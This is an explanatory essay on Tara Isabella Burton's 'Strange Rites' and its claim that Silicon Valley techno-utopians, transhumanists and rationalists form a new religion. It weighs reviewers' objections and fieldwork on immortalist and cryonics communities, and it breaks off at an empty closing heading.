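# Tara Isabella Burton's "Strange Rites" on techno-utopians and transhumanists as a new religion

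## What is "Strange Rites", and what does it count as a religion?

*Strange Rites: New Religions for a Godless World* is a book about religion in the United States by Tara Isabella Burton, an American journalist, novelist and theologian. PublicAffairs published it in June 2020. Burton argues that Americans who leave their churches mostly remain religious and build new faiths out of things that look secular, such as exercise classes, fan fiction or political activism. One of her cases is Silicon Valley culture, where she finds a belief that technology can perfect human beings and society. She calls this belief techno-utopianism and counts transhumanists and the rationalist community among its followers.

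Burton earned a doctorate in theology at Trinity College, Oxford, in 2017, according to Writer's Digest's author page *Tara Isabella Burton*. She was the staff religion reporter at Vox and then a columnist at Religion News Service, according to the publisher's page for *Strange Rites* (2022). David Zahl (2020) noted in Christianity Today that she was a recent convert to Christianity when the book came out, though Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow (2020), in The Nation's *Among the Nonbelievers*, found only one passing reference in the book to Burton's faith.

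The book opens with *Sleep No More*, a nearly wordless version of *Macbeth* in Manhattan in which the actors mingled with the audience and took single spectators aside for private scenes. According to Jason Morgan's *An American Hodgepodge of Religious Kookery*, a review for the New Oxford Review, Burton began reporting on the show in 2012 and met people who had gone hundreds of times. Some of them had formed online communities around it. If a pollster had asked these regulars their religion, they presumably would not have named a play, and Burton's subject is this gap between what people answer and what they do. Tuhus-Dubrow, however, noticed only a handful of quotations from interviews in the book; the rest of the material comes largely from surveys, books, the press and social media.

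### The Nones and the Remixed

"Nones" is the pollsters' word for people who report no religious affiliation. The Pew Research Center, whose surveys Burton relies on, includes atheists, agnostics and people who answer "nothing in particular" in this group (Alper, 2024, *Religious 'Nones' in America*). Burton says they make up about a quarter of American adults and almost 40 percent of those born after 1990, and she calls them the largest and fastest-growing religious group in the country. She also gives their number as 81 million, which is too high if it refers to adults. A quarter of American adults would have been nearer 65 million, while 81 million is about a quarter of the whole population, including children.

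Few of these people are convinced unbelievers. Burton cites a 2018 Pew study in which 72 percent of the unaffiliated believed in a higher power or spiritual force, with 17 percent believing in the God of the Bible and 55 percent in something else.

Her own word for the people she is interested in is "Remixed", and she sorts them into three kinds:

- **The spiritual but not religious**, 27 percent of Americans, may pray or meditate and even name a tradition as theirs, but they keep away from organised worship. Burton's example is a yoga devotee in New York with an altar of personal objects at home.
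- **The faithful Nones** do similar things without thinking of themselves as religious in any way.
- **The religious hybrids** belong to a tradition and add to it freely. Tuhus-Dubrow imagines one who sometimes attends a Presbyterian church, lights Shabbat candles and meditates with an app.

The third kind makes the Remixed a much larger group than the Nones. In his review *Strange Rites*, the sociologist Bradley Campbell (2020) cites figures from the book showing that about 60 percent of American Christians believe in at least one of astrology, reincarnation, psychics and spiritual energy in objects, and that 29 percent believe in reincarnation. Joseph Minich (2020), reviewing the book for Modern Reformation, puts Burton's total for the Remixed at probably half of America.

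Reviewers disagree about how the Nones relate to the Remixed. Stefan Beck, in the Washington Examiner's *The rite stuff*, treats the Nones as a subset of the Remixed, while Liz Wolfe (2020), in *The Sins and Virtues of New Religions*, treats the two groups as overlapping. If being Remixed requires belief in something higher, Wolfe must be right, because 28 percent of the Nones in the 2018 study reported no such belief. An atheist engineer who expects technology to defeat death would be among that 28 percent. The survey figures therefore don't show that he is religious, so Burton needs a definition of religion that doesn't require a god.

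The Nones' share of adults has changed since Burton wrote. Pew found that it nearly doubled from 16 percent in 2007 to 31 percent in 2022, but in December 2025 the National Catholic Reporter described the rise as stalled. Pew's latest survey, which ran from 30 January to 18 June 2026, found 28 percent Nones, 40 percent Protestants and 21 percent Catholics (*Religious affiliation*). The Nones are therefore the largest group only if Protestants are split into their branches, and on Pew's numbers they have stopped growing. Gallup, however, found a record 24 percent in 2025, after four years at 21 or 22 percent (Christian Today, *Religious 'nones' reach record high in US*).

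Neither pollster sees a large-scale return to church. Cooperman and colleagues (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any generation they can follow over time has become more religious. The signals are mixed because the youngest adults attend services more often than those slightly older. According to figures from the same report in the Catholic Standard's *Pew*, 41 percent of people aged about 18 to 22 attend at least monthly, against 27 percent of those aged about 23 to 26. In earlier surveys, too, new adults were fairly religious at first but later became less so. Burton's "about a quarter" has therefore held up well, but her "fastest-growing" has not, at least on Pew's evidence. Her main claim depends on neither, since it concerns what people do with religion, whatever affiliation they report.

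### Four elements of religion

Burton starts from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917), a founder of the discipline. According to The Gospel Coalition's review of the book, Durkheim classified religions more by what their members do together than by their statements of faith. Burton draws above all on his idea of "collective effervescence", the shared intoxication people feel when they join in an action with symbolic weight for all of them. In Durkheim's account, this energy keeps a religion going and comes from the participants themselves, so a crowd can produce it without a god or a priest. Beck also traces Burton's definition of religion to the sociologist Peter Berger and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz.

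Wolfe explains the four elements of that definition. *Meaning* is a way of telling good from evil and a sense of what life is about. *Purpose* is a person's part in that larger picture. *Community* is the people one relies on and, Minich adds, works with towards the purpose. *Ritual* is how the group marks the passage of time, with ceremonies of mourning, celebration, coming of age or penitence.

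Burton applies the scheme to wellness culture, which has no church. In her account, its meaning is that people are born good, but drug companies, processed food and civilisation itself trick them out of their best life. Its purpose is therefore a duty to look after oneself before anyone else. Community and ritual come from places such as SoulCycle, a chain of studios where people ride exercise bikes by candlelight while an instructor calls out mottoes about their reason for existing.

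An ordinary congregation provides all four elements. Campbell's example is a Christian who finds meaning in theology and purpose in following Christ, and who meets every week with people who share her view of the world. Burton thinks people can now get these elements from different sources. Her new religions may not supply all four because, she writes, "they no longer have to". A person can find community in a fandom, meaning in social justice activism or techno-utopianism, and ritual in a yoga class. Casper ter Kuile and Angie Thurston of Harvard Divinity School, whom Burton cites, call this "unbundling".

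Her most concrete case is a funeral. Iris, a New York social worker and self-described lax Jew, lost her husband, whose main spiritual interest was the occult. She stayed away from his born-again Christian family's memorial service in his home town and arranged her own in New York. A Jewish friend recited the Mourners' Kaddish, guests told stories about him, and they played an orchestral version of the theme from *The Legend of Zelda*, his favourite video game. By any survey question, the gathering was outside organised religion, but it still served as a funeral, with an order of service that Iris had to invent herself.

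Campbell concludes from the rule about separate sources that something can work as a religion to a greater or lesser degree in a given person's life, since each element can be stronger or weaker. A plain yes or no therefore tells us little. He compares this to Max Weber's "ideal types", pure cases that a sociologist describes to measure how far real ones depart from them. On this reading, techno-utopianism could be most of one programmer's religion and a small part of another's. This is a low bar for what counts as religion, and Tuhus-Dubrow thinks it is a stretch for Burton to describe Silicon Valley in religious terms.

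### Institutional and intuitional faith

According to Burton, Americans have long made up their own religions. She describes the country's religious history as a pendulum swinging between institutional and "intuitional" religion. Institutional religion places authority in a church, its clergy and its creed, while intuitional religion places it in people's "experiential emotions", or gut instinct. Intuitional believers tend to regard outside rules as oppressive, even evil. They usually also believe that society has stifled a natural and perhaps divine potential in each person, who must now recover it.

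Colonial Americans already practised astrology and fortune-telling alongside their official Protestantism. In the nineteenth century, the Transcendentalists around Ralph Waldo Emerson defended the individual soul against a society that Emerson thought was conspiring against it, and Spiritualists tried to talk with the dead. Burton gives special weight to New Thought, which began with Phineas Quimby, a clockmaker and faith healer from New Hampshire, and taught that people could improve their lives by thinking rightly. Charles Benjamin Newcomb's *All's Right with the World* (1897) gave readers sentences to repeat, such as "I am well" and "I am opulent". In 1952 the pastor Norman Vincent Peale brought the idea into mainstream Protestantism with *The Power of Positive Thinking*. Burton regards today's wellness industry as the heir of New Thought.

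In a passage from her third chapter that Minich quotes, Burton gives three reasons why the present wave is more likely to last than earlier ones, though it might still recede as they did. The first is "the absence of wider demographic pressure". Someone with an unusual faith can now find others who share it and keep it more easily than in the past, when family and neighbours mostly belonged to a church.

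Her second reason is consumer capitalism. Companies have taken over practices that used to belong to a grassroots fringe and given them a kind of institution, with a brand, premises and a budget. Burton puts the wellness market at $4.2 trillion. Shareholders want a chain of studios to continue, so it is less likely to dissolve than a nineteenth-century Spiritualist circle whose medium moved away.

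The internet is the third. It brings scattered people together, but Burton's larger point is that fans online learned to rewrite the stories they loved and to demand a say in how those stories continued. She thinks they came to want the same creative role in their spiritual lives, and she compares the effect to that of the printing press on Protestantism.

Burton bases this argument on conditions, and no survey in the book follows Remixed believers over the years to see whether they stay Remixed. Wolfe's impression is that these faiths may be less durable than the old ones, because they offer little community and often have little room for children or old people. Both views could be right, since any one of the new religions could fade within a decade while people keep the habit of assembling their own, and Burton's three reasons are mostly about that habit.

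### Where the techno-utopians come in

According to its table of contents, the 2022 paperback of Burton's *Strange Rites* has an introduction, nine chapters and a conclusion. The first three chapters cover definitions and history, and the next four are case studies of Harry Potter fandom, wellness, witchcraft and sexual utopias. The eighth chapter, "Two Doctrines for a Godless World", covers the techno-utopians (the chapters are unnumbered, so this is by count).

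The other doctrine in that chapter is social justice culture. Burton pairs the two because both are "fundamentally eschatological yet thoroughly materialist", a phrase Minich quotes. An eschatology is a doctrine of how history ends and who is saved, and Burton means that both movements expect such an ending on earth, without divine help. The ninth chapter, "Twilight of the Chads", covers a reactionary right that wants the old hierarchies back.

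Burton treats these last three movements, unlike yoga or fan fiction, as rivals to become a new civil religion, a shared public faith that could give a whole society a purpose. She declines to name a winner. Zahl, reading her in the summer of 2020, thought social justice culture was ahead. He wrote that the techno-utopians had the fewest adherents of the three but by far the most money, and that they owned the platforms on which the other two were fighting.

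Burton's label covers several groups, including transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. Some hope for longer, healthier lives in their current bodies, while others hope for minds that run on computers. Transhumanism is older than Silicon Valley and extends beyond it, but Burton focuses on its followers there.

The rationalists are a community that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members try to find and correct the biases in their own thinking. They are an odd presence in a book about intuitional religion because they set out to check gut instinct. The other half of Burton's definition links them to her other cases. In a passage that Morgan quotes, she writes that techno-utopians share with occultists and wellness enthusiasts a "fundamental distrust, if not outright contempt, for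 institutions and scripts".

Burton places both groups beside "proponents of the Californian Ideology", as quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review of *Strange Rites*. She takes the term from Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who coined it in 1995 for the tech industry's mixture of hippie and free-market ideals.

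## What does Burton say techno-utopians believe and practise?

Barbrook and Cameron meant their term as a criticism. In their essay, as posted on Nettime, an internet mailing list, they marvel that hippies and squares had produced a creed together less than thirty years after fighting over People's Park in Berkeley. They call it a "contradictory mix of technological determinism and libertarian individualism". A technological determinist thinks technology determines the course of history regardless of what people want, while a libertarian wants the state to let individuals choose for themselves. The two views fit together badly, because people have little left to choose if technology has already determined their future. Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview with Barbrook, traces part of the essay's inspiration to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. Marxists use "ideology"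 to mean a set of ideas that makes a ruling group's interests look like common sense.

Burton keeps the term "techno-utopian" but uses it to describe a faith. According to Patheos' *The Old Gods or the New?*, she means the "personal asceticism and secular millenarianism" of Silicon Valley leaders such as Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. Millenarians expect a coming age of perfection, and techno-utopians expect science to bring it about. They borrow from the Stoics, Zen Buddhism and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence researcher whose writing started the rationalist community. They still favour the free market, because companies that depend on disruption don't want regulators in their way, but this has become the political side of a creed about death and self-mastery.

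*Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes how a small group of future-minded Californians took up transhumanist ideas in the late 1980s. It connects them with the culture that Barbrook and Cameron attacked. The Patheos reviewer uses the term for the whole movement, but Burton lists its proponents as one group among several.

### A faulty body and a biased brain

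In a podcast interview, Hope in Source's *Very Online (Strange Rites)* (2020), Burton said that understanding a movement as a religion means asking what its meaning and purpose are and where it locates evil. In her account, techno-utopians locate evil in human biology. In a passage that Tuhus-Dubrow quotes in The Nation, she writes that they see the body as a source of "moral evil" and think people are held back by "mortal meat sacks and shifty synapses", meaning bodies that die and brains that reason badly.

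Techno-utopians think people are flawed from birth and look to civilisation, in the form of science, for the cure. This is nearly the opposite of the wellness doctrine, which blames civilisation. Wolfe mentions their interest in biohacking, which means altering one's own body with diets, drugs or devices, as a way to make up for the limits of the natural self.

Before *Strange Rites*, Burton described the rationalists' view of the brain in a January 2019 column for Religion News Service, *If God is dead, is it OK if we save ourselves?* Rationalists, she wrote, believe that evolution programmed the brain to be irrational, and they point to its automatic biases and its need to find meaning. They also believe that a person can "hack" these tendencies with enough intellectual discipline. This view fits awkwardly with Burton's theory of religion. Meaning is the first of her four elements of religion,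 and she thinks everybody looks for it, but by her own account rationalists regard the search as a symptom of the brain's irrationality.

Burton says techno-utopians respond to this diagnosis by trying to optimise themselves and then everything else. Her column moves from "self-purification", the removal of one's biases, to "societal purification" and an earthly kingdom of maximum mental efficiency. Her book extends the idea to the universe. The New York Journal of Books quotes her as writing that techno-utopians "envision the telos of the universe as optimization" (a telos is the end towards which a thing naturally tends). Minich quotes her conclusion, where they dream of a world in which everyone becomes an "optimally efficient" machine.

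Her examples for the body are more concrete. The Gospel Coalition cites a page on parabiosis, an experimental treatment in which older people receive the blood of the young, and describes Thiel as a heavy funder of it. In the podcast, Burton named him among the "very extreme people" she had picked to illustrate something milder and much more common. A programmer who tracks his sleep and reads about cognitive bias would presumably be a milder case.

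### The "Twelve Virtues of Rationality"

Burton's column opens with a quotation from *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, a short list that Yudkowsky published in 2006 and that she treats as the rationalists' unofficial manifesto. Eleven of the virtues are curiosity, relinquishment, lightness, evenness, argument, empiricism, simplicity, humility, perfectionism, precision and scholarship. Yudkowsky calls the other one nameless, places it before the rest, and lists it at the end as "the void". Burton quotes his promise that someone who practises the techniques for many years, under strict constraints, may "glimpse the center" and see that all the techniques are one.

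She thinks his language takes two ideas from religion, purification and "gnostic knowledge", which in the history of religion means a saving truth that only initiates have.

Much in the text supports Burton on purification, and she could have quoted stronger lines than she did. Some paragraphs, read without the title, might pass for advice to monks. Under relinquishment, Yudkowsky tells readers to "submit yourself to ordeals and test yourself in fire". Under perfectionism, he says that people who correct their errors begin to notice more of them, and that noticing one is a sign of readiness for "the next level". He warns that in mathematics a mountain of good deeds cannot "atone for a single sin". He also calls the whole discipline "the Way" and advises against talking about it too much.

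Her case for hidden knowledge is much weaker. Yudkowsky says the knowledge is in probability theory, decision theory, social psychology and other subjects that anyone can study. He thinks people who smile wisely and refuse to argue cut themselves off from help, and he wants disputes settled by a test that "lets reality judge". He licensed the text so that anyone can copy it unaltered, and offered a pamphlet version with instructions for cutting and stapling. Some of it can be learned only through long practice, but the same is true of playing the violin or performing surgery.

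The void looks more mystical in Burton's column than in Yudkowsky's original, partly because she doesn't mention that he took it from Miyamoto Musashi, a seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman whom he quotes at length. Musashi taught that a fighter who thinks only of parrying or striking will fail to cut his enemy, so he must intend the cut in every movement. Yudkowsky applies this to thinking. Each step must aim at the correct answer, and following the proper procedure doesn't excuse getting it wrong.

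Yudkowsky then imagines a student who believes that being rational means trusting the Great Teacher, who says that the sky is green. The student looks up and sees blue. If he tells himself that rationality requires him to believe the Teacher, he loses his chance to find out that he was wrong about rationality. Yudkowsky leaves the highest virtue unnamed because any description of it, including "Bayesian decision theory", may be mistaken, and nobody can discover the mistake by comparing the description with itself. The void is therefore a safeguard against turning a formula or a teacher into an authority. The word has religious roots, since Musashi's void is a Buddhist idea, but that brings it closer to the Zen in the Patheos reviewer's list than to Gnosticism.

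Burton's step from the self to society has no basis in this text. The twelve virtues concern how one person should reason. Yudkowsky writes that the art must have some purpose outside itself but doesn't say what it is. He doesn't promise perfection either, and under humility he writes that nobody in this world achieves it. Burton ends her column by saying that the new utopians have lost the traditional sense of human frailty, but Yudkowsky reminds his readers of their frailty in almost every paragraph. A Christian would instead notice the absence of grace, because the student has to do all the correcting himself. That absence fits Burton's larger argument about salvation better than her remarks on secret knowledge do.

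### From the blogs to the Secular Solstice

Burton describes a loose community that exists mostly online. Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and later moved to LessWrong. A psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex. Readers of these blogs argued in the comments and sometimes met. In *Rational Magic*, a later essay on the movement for The New Atlantis, Burton mentions both a big meetup she attended in 2018 and the shared houses where rationalists tried to live by their principles.

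Some of them also celebrated the Secular Solstice, a godless midwinter ceremony of songs, readings and candles. Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice* dates the first one to New York in 2013. Its founder, Raymond Arnold, was a web developer in his twenties who had grown up Catholic and become a humanist. A year later he took it to Oakland, where about 130 people, nearly all white and mostly under 30, sat in a humanist hall with candles in their laps. They listened to people talk about death and the suicides of loved ones, and they sang "Let It Snow". One of those giving readings told them that the universe is hard and that anyone who wants a softer one will have to build it. Arnold cheerfully accepted the comparison to religion, saying that he too was bringing a community together to talk about what mattered to it.

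Burton attended the New York ceremony in December 2018 and described it in Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*. About 100 people gathered in a theatre in midtown Manhattan, where Daniel Speyer, who taught mechanical engineering at Cooper Union, presided. The group began by consecrating the room, turning east, south, west and north and promising to honour the virtues that tradition assigns to each direction. They stood and called out "I am here" to commit themselves to improving the world for later generations. A bearded man in a black robe gave speeches about being alive and being together.

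The mood alternated between cheerful and sombre. Attendees sang "Here Comes the Sun", Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" and a song from the video game *Portal*, which Burton compares to a hymnal because everyone shared the references. Other songs were about the certainty of death and a universe without a designer. Attendees put out LED candles one by one while they thought about dying in a world without built-in meaning. In one song, the singer described what different methods of burial would do to his body, then suggested in the last verse that anti-ageing science or freezing might defeat death.

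Many people at the Solstice told Burton that they wanted to "hack into the good of religion". She takes this to mean keeping the part of religion that binds a group together and confirms its values, while removing God and any metaphysical claims. One man said that he didn't want to throw the baby out with the bathwater, and that in a hundred years people would look back on the Solstice as the start of a new era. Another person remembered the previous year's event as the moment when strangers had become a community, which is close to what Durkheim meant by collective effervescence.

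Burton retold the evening in 2023, and the second version is starker. In it, the candles stand for superstitions, and the participants snuff them out until the room should be totally dark, but one candle would not go out. She also writes that the ceremony left only one hope, which was to support research into prolonging life or abolishing death. In the report she wrote the week of the ceremony in 2018, death was one of several problems that participants promised to help science solve, and giving money was enough. The earlier version is better evidence because she published the later one more than four years afterwards, when she had an argument to make about rationalism's decline.

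The Solstice is limited evidence of a techno-utopian ritual, because the people in the theatre were rationalists, effective altruists (who try to work out scientifically how to do the most good) and members of related secular groups. Neither of Burton's reports mentions a technology magnate among them. The people whose rituals she describes are therefore not the people she relies on for much of her evidence about the movement's money and its attempts to overcome death. The two groups share some beliefs, and the burial song is the best example, but a gathering of a hundred New Yorkers can't show that Silicon Valley's executives practise such rituals.

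### Salvation on this earth

The last verse of that song summarizes the eschatology. The Patheos reviewer finds two ways to escape death in Burton's account. One is cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and the other is mind uploading, transferring a mind's contents to a computer. Someone who signs up for cryonics expects to get a body back, as in the Christian resurrection, whereas an uploaded mind would leave its body behind, rather like a soul. Tuhus-Dubrow adds the Singularity, which she describes as the moment when humans and technology fully merge, and she agrees with Burton that it resembles a religious vision of the end.

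Burton argues that techno-utopians expect to produce salvation themselves, in this world, whereas religious believers have usually expected it from God and often in another world. In the column she writes that "salvation has been relocalized". In a passage from the book that The Gospel Coalition quotes, she says the new utopians still want transcendence, though "not off the material plane but rather within it", and that whoever achieves it reaches "a kind of earthly divinity". The Solstice speakers had said something similar years before she wrote. Alex Altair, who helped to organise the Oakland ceremony, told the audience in 2014 that no God limits either suffering or the good that people can do.

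She developed this thesis partly against the commentator Andrew Sullivan, who had argued in December 2018 that the social justice movement was a substitute for a lost Christianity. Burton agreed that it was a kind of religion, but she thought the new movements were not simply substitutes, because they had changed the doctrine by putting their trust in human beings. She saw an optimism in them that Sullivan had missed, and she compared them to the Marxists, who had also expected a secular end of history. She left open whether this optimism is justified. On whether the attempts to overcome human limits are doomed, she wrote only that "maybe they are".

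It is harder to establish what her chapter says about artificial intelligence. The reviews in The Nation, Patheos and The Gospel Coalition describe its treatment of the body, death and technology, but none mentions the fear that a machine could destroy humanity. Tuhus-Dubrow's review describes the Singularity as a merger, which is the hopeful version; the word can also mean the point at which machine intelligence outruns human control. The chapter may discuss this fear even though the reviews don't mention it. However, the 2019 column introduces Yudkowsky only as an AI researcher, while by 2023 Burton was describing the danger from hostile AI as his chief interest. As far as the column and these reviews show, her early account covers the techno-utopians' hope of a heaven but omits the fear of an apocalypse, which was the half of his part of the movement's eschatology that Yudkowsky cared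 about most.

### The argument with social justice culture

Burton pairs techno-utopians with social justice activists because both hope for a perfected earth. Both also refuse to accept biology as fate. In the passage from The Gospel Coalition, the activists hope to overturn the gender binary and the technologists hope to overturn death. Minich notes that both accept the sexual revolution and distrust tradition, but that activists look for redemption in a changed culture and technologists in changed bodies. Micah Meadowcroft, in *Strange Rites in a Spiritual Wilderness* (Genealogies of Modernity), suspects that each group would find the other's paradise a nightmare, and that they might still build them side by side.

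In a passage Wolfe quotes, Burton finds two ideas of the self in social justice culture. One is that an unjust society has warped the natural goodness of the people it marginalises, and the other is that nobody has a self apart from their place in society. The Patheos reviewer explains that these are hard to reconcile because activists want to free the inner self, but if society has made that self entirely, it is unclear who would be left to free. Burton still thinks the movement combines the four elements of religion in an "internally cohesive way", a phrase Christianity Today quotes.

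Techno-utopians have a simpler picture, in which the mind runs on poor hardware that its owner can improve or replace. Yudkowsky writes of "the biases that all humans share", so the flaw does not depend on race, sex or class, and nobody's social position gives them a better view of the truth.

Rationalists and social justice activists therefore disagree about whether reason can be neutral. Rationalists hope that correcting enough biases will bring people closer to seeing the world as it is. Social justice activists give authority to lived experience and suspect that people who claim to be neutral are hiding their own interests. The Patheos reviewer compares rationalists to an encyclopaedist, who classifies facts, and activists to a genealogist, who exposes the power behind the classification. He takes this scheme from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and Burton does not use it herself.

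Burton is closer to the activists on this point. In the 2020 podcast she called the objective, rational person a "pleasant fiction", no matter how many cognitive biases someone learns to correct, because people think with bodies and in languages they did not choose. She thought the social justice movement and parts of the reactionary right had understood this. Her reasons differed from theirs and came from her faith. She said that a religion in which God became a particular man should expect knowledge to be embodied too. She was also wary of how much the technology industry prizes freedom for "a certain kind of smart person". She was more relaxed about the technology itself. She said it would be great if it meant that more people got fed, and, using a rationalist phrase, that she was open to "updating on that".

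## Does the comparison with religion hold?

Most reviewers of *Strange Rites* said little about the techno-utopians. Liz Wolfe, an editor at Reason magazine, wrote one substantive sentence about them, on biohacking. Stefan Beck of the Washington Examiner covered them and sexual utopians together in half a sentence. The reviewer for The Spectator skipped them and complained that Burton had ignored environmentalism. Only Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow in The Nation and the reviewer for Patheos discussed them at any length, and neither had any evidence about them beyond Burton's own.

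The book's broad scope may be partly to blame. Wolfe mainly complains that Burton "tackles too much", covering everyone from biohackers to "incels" (men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners), plus the history, in about 250 pages. Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* likens parts of the book to a "dizzying catalog". Minich quotes the chapter on sex at page 163 and the one on the far right at page 212, so techno-utopians and social justice activists, who come between them, share fewer than fifty pages. That is little space for techno-utopians, who include billionaires, cryonicists and bloggers and don't all want the same things.

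### A definition that fits the Mets

Scott D. Moringiello, who teaches Catholic studies at DePaul University, thinks that almost anything can be a religion if all it has to provide is meaning, purpose, community and ritual. He writes that the New York Mets provide all four for some fans, and so do the stock market, the military and dormitory life. He suspects that Burton chose her cases because they are what she and other graduates of selective colleges come across. The Spectator's reviewer also can't tell what Burton counts as a religion. Sometimes she seems to expect a religion to be serious, and at other times she accepts fandom, although fans who talk about their "canon" are often half joking.

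This objection doesn't make Burton's claim about techno-utopians false, but if they are religious only in the way that Mets fans are, we learn little by calling them religious. To be informative, the claim would have to hold under a stricter definition of religion.

The reviewer for New Humanist (2020) calls Burton's framework "elastic" and argues that a religion also needs a sense of the inexpressible and some heaven, nirvana or oblivion to reach. Collective effervescence isn't enough, because a protest or a concert can produce it. Fandom and wellness fail this test, but the reviewer makes an exception for the Silicon Valley rationalists, who "yearn for the surpassing of humanity through technology".

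This is a striking concession from a humanist magazine, but it covers only half of the test. People who want to surpass humanity have a heaven to reach, but they may or may not have any sense of the inexpressible. The description also fits transhumanists better than rationalists, since Yudkowsky's twelve virtues include no promise of surpassing humanity.

*Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026) describes a similar dispute among scholars of religion. The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a "secular faith" because its followers expect to bring about a final escape from the human condition themselves. Boris Rähme calls it an ideology because most transhumanists believe in nothing supernatural. He also distinguishes moderate transhumanists, who want to build step by step on existing technology, from "profuse" ones, who speculate about what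 hypothetical machines might do. Horváth and Lovász accept this distinction and think only the profuse kind comes close to a religious eschatology.

If Rähme's division is right, the comparison with religion fits extreme figures such as Peter Thiel best and ordinary programmers less well. That would be a problem for Burton, who meant the extreme figures to illustrate something milder and much more common.

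### The missing religious feeling

Tuhus-Dubrow takes a different standard from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James worked mainly from people's own testimony about their inner lives. He thought a religious attitude had to contain something "solemn, serious, and tender", and that the sense of self tended to dissolve in it. Tuhus-Dubrow finds almost no such experience in *Strange Rites*, and thinks this is partly because Burton apparently interviewed so few people. Without that experience, she suspects, Burton's four elements may add up to no more than the sum of their parts.

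Burton did have some material of this kind. The candle ceremony she watched at the Secular Solstice was solemn, though the Monty Python song would presumably not qualify, because James also held that religious gladness "must not grin or snicker". But she mostly reports what people did and hoped for, with only a few words on how it felt.

Horváth and Lovász try to fill this gap with James's method. He gave four marks of a mystical experience: the person can't put it into words, seems to learn something from it, has it only briefly, and feels overtaken by it. Rather than interview people, Horváth and Lovász looked for these marks in transhumanist writings and in the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's fieldwork with the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members believe that technology is how people will become gods, as Mormonism promises.

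Horváth and Lovász's best example is a Mormon transhumanist who recalled an emergency procedure during childbirth. She said the machines had given life to her and her son, and she remembered listening to the hum of her "beloved machines". The two writers find all the hallmarks of religious experience, as William James described it, in accounts like this.

That is generous, because although the experience was brief and certainly overtook her, she described it easily and reported more gratitude than new insight. Many patients with no interest in transhumanism must have felt the same about a hospital ventilator. Another text they use, Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), fits James's account better, since its narrator describes a bliss beyond human feelings. But the narrator is an imaginary being from the future, so nobody has had the experience.

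Horváth and Lovász conclude that transhumanism "can function as a religion" where it leads to mystical experiences, and they ask for more fieldwork. Their evidence supports Burton on one point, that people can combine hope in technology with religious devotion. But the Mormons already had a church. Burton's scheme would class them as religious hybrids, and studying them reveals little about whether an atheist engineer has any religious feelings about technology.

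### Fieldwork among people who expect to live forever

Jeremy Cohen (2021), in *There is Mind All Over the Body*, his doctoral thesis at McMaster University in Canada, did the long interviews that Tuhus-Dubrow missed in Burton's book. From 2018 he made repeated short visits to three places:

- People Unlimited, a community of about 120 people in Scottsdale, Arizona, whose members say that they are physically immortal or working towards it
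- Alcor, a cryonics organisation in the same city
- RAADfest, a yearly festival "against aging and death" that draws more than a thousand people

Cohen recorded dozens of conversations, most of them at least three hours long. He also took part in life-coaching sessions, exercised at a gym run by immortalists and went to life-extension Christmas parties. He took no position on whether immortality is possible.

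He criticises scholars who treat famous figures such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil as representatives of all transhumanists, and the same criticism applies to Burton's reliance on Thiel and Elon Musk. His own work is also limited, because he left his California fieldwork out of the thesis and most members of People Unlimited don't call themselves transhumanists. He can therefore show what some life-extension activists are like, but not what people in Silicon Valley believe.

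The cryonicists are closest to the people Burton describes. In 2020 Alcor had more than 1,300 paying members and 181 frozen "patients". Many of the members Cohen spoke to regarded cryonics as a gamble with nothing to lose, because if revival is impossible they will simply stay dead. They sound more like gamblers than believers, even though the procedure may look like a preparation for resurrection.

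People Unlimited is much closer to a church. Its members meet twice a week. At one event they held hands with their eyes closed, and then people went on stage to give testimony, which they call "expressing". One woman shouted, "I'm not dying, I'm physically immortal!" During these testimonies the audience claps, calls out encouragement and jumps up. This fits Durkheim's account of religious ritual. The group also provides Burton's other elements of religion, since its members share an explanation of death, a duty to overcome it and a close circle of friends.

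The group's history also supports Burton's view. The founders, Charles and Bernadeane Brown, came from evangelical homes and at first preached immortality with a liberal Christian message. Cohen traces the group's belief in the power of the mind to New Thought, which Burton regards as the source of wellness culture. The New Thought writer Prentice Mulford, who died in 1891, claimed that people could keep their bodies for as long as their spirits wanted to use them.

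This Christian background also supports an objection by Micah Meadowcroft in Genealogies of Modernity. Burton ends her book by calling techno-utopianism and its two rivals "pagan" because they find the sacred within the world. Meadowcroft replies that all three still use Christian language. Moringiello agrees that the movements Burton describes make more sense as reactions against Christianity. Meadowcroft and Moringiello seem to be right, at least about People Unlimited.

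Its members nevertheless reject the word "religion", which they associate with institutional control, and most of them rolled their eyes at "spiritual but not religious". Burton attributes the same distrust of institutions to intuitional believers. Cohen respects the members' wishes and instead uses "new secular spiritual movement" for groups that resemble religions but don't claim to be religious.

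Cohen is just as sceptical of scholars who rule religion out. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, for example, argued in 2005 that transhumanism isn't a religion because it gives no ultimate answer about the meaning of life. Cohen thinks arguments like this take their idea of religion from Christianity. But Hopkins's point also counts against Burton, because meaning is the first of her four elements. People who live longer still have to decide what their lives are for, although they have more time to do so.

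A few groups accept the label of religion. Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius satellite radio, started the Terasem Movement in 2004. Its faith has a creed that includes "Death Is Optional", and its followers store personal files that they hope future technology can use to rebuild their minds. The Church of Perpetual Life in Florida holds monthly services where its leaders present the latest research on ageing. These groups show that a techno-utopian religion can exist, but according to Cohen, most transhumanists don't describe themselves as religious.

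Cohen is closer to Burton on eschatology. He finds that immortalists and transhumanists share a "teleological and millenarian" view of the future, in which history is progress towards the end of humanity's present, limited state. They expect to get there by their own efforts, which is very close to Burton's idea of salvation on earth. Cohen reached this finding by spending time with people she doesn't discuss.

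### Is the body a "moral evil"?

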